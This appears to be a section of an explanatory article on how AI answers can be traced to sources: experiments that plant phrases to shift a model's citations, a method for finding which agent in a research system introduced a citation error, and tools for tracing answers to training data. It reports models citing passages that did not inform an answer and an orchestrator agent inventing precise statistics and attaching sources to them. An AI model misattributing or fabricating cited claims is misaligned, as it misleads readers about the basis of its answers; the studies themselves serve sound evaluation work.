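ContextCite did no better, with an AUROC of 0.507 on Qwen2.5 7B. The best signals compared the model's probabilities for the number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. These signals mostly show whether the model has stored a fact, not whether it used its memory. Qwen2.5 7B could supply 220 of the numbers without any passages, but still followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. Even at the best cut-off, fewer than half of the claims the detector flagged came from memory.

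Changing the source is more reliable than any of these detectors and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Anyone who uploads a document to a chatbot can change a figure in it and ask the same question in a new conversation.

### Planting words in another source

These tests show whether an answer depends on a source, but not why the model cites one source instead of another. To examine this, Wallat and colleagues gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer with citations, five Wikipedia passages per question. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase alone is not evidence, so the model should still cite the original passage.

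When a phrase was added to a randomly chosen passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for relevant passages the model had not cited before and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These percentages cover only cases where the phrase appeared again in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still available.

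They also counted how often the model cites the same passage without the added words, a control that the original test lacked. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in the answer 100% of the time without the added words, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited, and 79–90% of the time with them. The 79–90% rate therefore doesn't show that the added words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the planted phrase, so their 55% may not have this flaw.

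For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero. The added words moved the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as about one citation in seven, but their counts give 12.9% overall, which is closer to one in eight.

They also tested three models that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model to search for answers, rewarding correct ones. None moved its citations significantly less often, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. This result makes sense because the training gives the full reward for a right answer even if the model cites the wrong passage.

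Khan and Bhuyan call the moved citations unfaithful, but they acknowledge that the model may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the changed cartoon passage contains words from the answer. A moved citation also doesn't prove that the original one was unfaithful, because the model could have used the Ledger article both times. The test does show that matching words can determine which source a model cites.

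van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a similar pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones affected the decision to cite. In a question about the capital of Uganda, the decision depended heavily on a match between "Uganda" in the document and "Uganda" in the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most important factors. They conclude that a model can decide what to cite through a process that runs in parallel to answering. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from questions about single facts.

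### Finding the agent that made the mistake

In a research system made up of several agents, a claim can change hands many times before it reaches the reader. Typically, searcher agents summarize web pages, researcher agents turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find where a citation error entered. They start with a sentence in the report that its citations don't support, and compare it with everything the last agent received. An automatic judge looks for four kinds of error:

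- The agent's input doesn't support the sentence, so the agent invented at least part of it.
- The sentence relies on input that had no citation.
- The input had citations, but the agent left them all out.
- The agent kept some of the citations but not all the necessary ones.

If the judge finds no error, the software moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting text and repeats the check. It stops when it finds an error or reaches the original web page. On 50 sentences that people also labeled, the judge chose the same label 76% of the time.

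Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions:

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors that began with the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors that were inventions | 31% | 11% | 95% |

The orchestrator was the largest source of errors in all three reports, but the kind of error differed. AI-Q and MS-Agent use stronger models for their orchestrators, whose mistakes were mostly missing or incomplete citations. TrajectoryKit uses the smaller gpt-oss-20b for every agent, and most of the mistakes at each stage were fabrications. Its orchestrator often cited a source for a precise statistic it had invented. Hirsch and colleagues think the model matters more than the system's design, but they didn't test this by swapping models within one system.

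The method probably attributes too many errors to the orchestrator. In AI-Q, 71% of the sampled sentences from researcher agents contained mistakes, compared with 31% of those from the orchestrator. Some of the researcher agents' mistakes never reach the report. But the software also works backwards and stops at the first error it finds, so if a researcher agent invents a claim without a citation and the orchestrator copies it, the error is attributed to the orchestrator for relying on uncited text.

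The diagnosis suggested two simple repairs, which Hirsch and colleagues tested separately in AI-Q on 50 questions:

| | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Orchestrator receives excerpts from web pages instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Orchestrator's instructions forbid using uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither repair noticeably changed the quality of the reports. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the gains of about five points could be due to chance. Both repairs are still worth trying because they are simple.

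This method locates errors by comparing texts, so it doesn't show whether an agent used its input. If an agent writes a claim from memory and its input happens to support the claim, the sentence passes.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

If an answer came from memory, its origin lies in the text that the model learned from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, introduced a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data behind OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The tool works in five steps:

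1. It finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the passages that are least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long and contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by their relevance to the question and answer.

OLMoTrace searches a model's training data for passages that match the wording of its answer. When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data and showed the documents that contained them. A user could then open the original web page and judge whether it was reliable. The search uses a sorted index of the training data, so it takes only about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

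A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document or that the document supports the claim. Ai2's Hanna Hajishirzi told GeekWire that "scientifically, we won't say this is the cause". A page that quotes a myth to debunk it would also match an answer that repeats the myth. Verbatim search can also miss a source after small changes in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a snippet often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first, unless the snippet was very short.

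Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how the model's output would change if a document had been missing from the training data, without training the model again:

influence of document z = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each model parameter, and H adjusts for the curvature of the loss. The score is high if training on the document also makes the answer more probable. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the answer's gradient is (2, 1). Ignoring H, a document with the gradient (1, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and a document with the gradient (1, −2) scores 0.

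The formula assumes that the model was trained until its loss reached a minimum, but developers rarely train large models that far. It also estimates the effect of only one document at a time. If a hundred pages say that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, removing one may change almost nothing, even though the model learned the fact from those pages together.

*Under the Influence* tests influence methods by retraining small models. The researchers trained a second model without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern, to confirm that the first model had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether influence methods could pick the same sentences out of the full training data. The sentences with high scores were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern.

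*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied an influence method to a model with 8 billion parameters, but keyword search was better at finding documents that state a given fact. The influence scores may still be correct, because a document can make an answer more probable without stating it. For the same reason, a high influence score is not evidence that the answer is true.

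Both approaches require the full training data, and influence functions also require the model's parameters. Ai2 publishes both for its Olmo models, which allowed two researchers at Georgia Tech to use influence functions to study where a model's social reasoning comes from (Ai2, *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, 2026). Most leading companies keep their training data secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that training data is among the subjects on which companies disclose least, and that their average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Liu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs makes copyrighted text and personal information in the training data easier to find, which gives companies a reason not to offer one. People who use closed models can still test whether an answer depends on a document they supply,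 but they can't trace an answer that came from the model's memory to the documents it was trained on.
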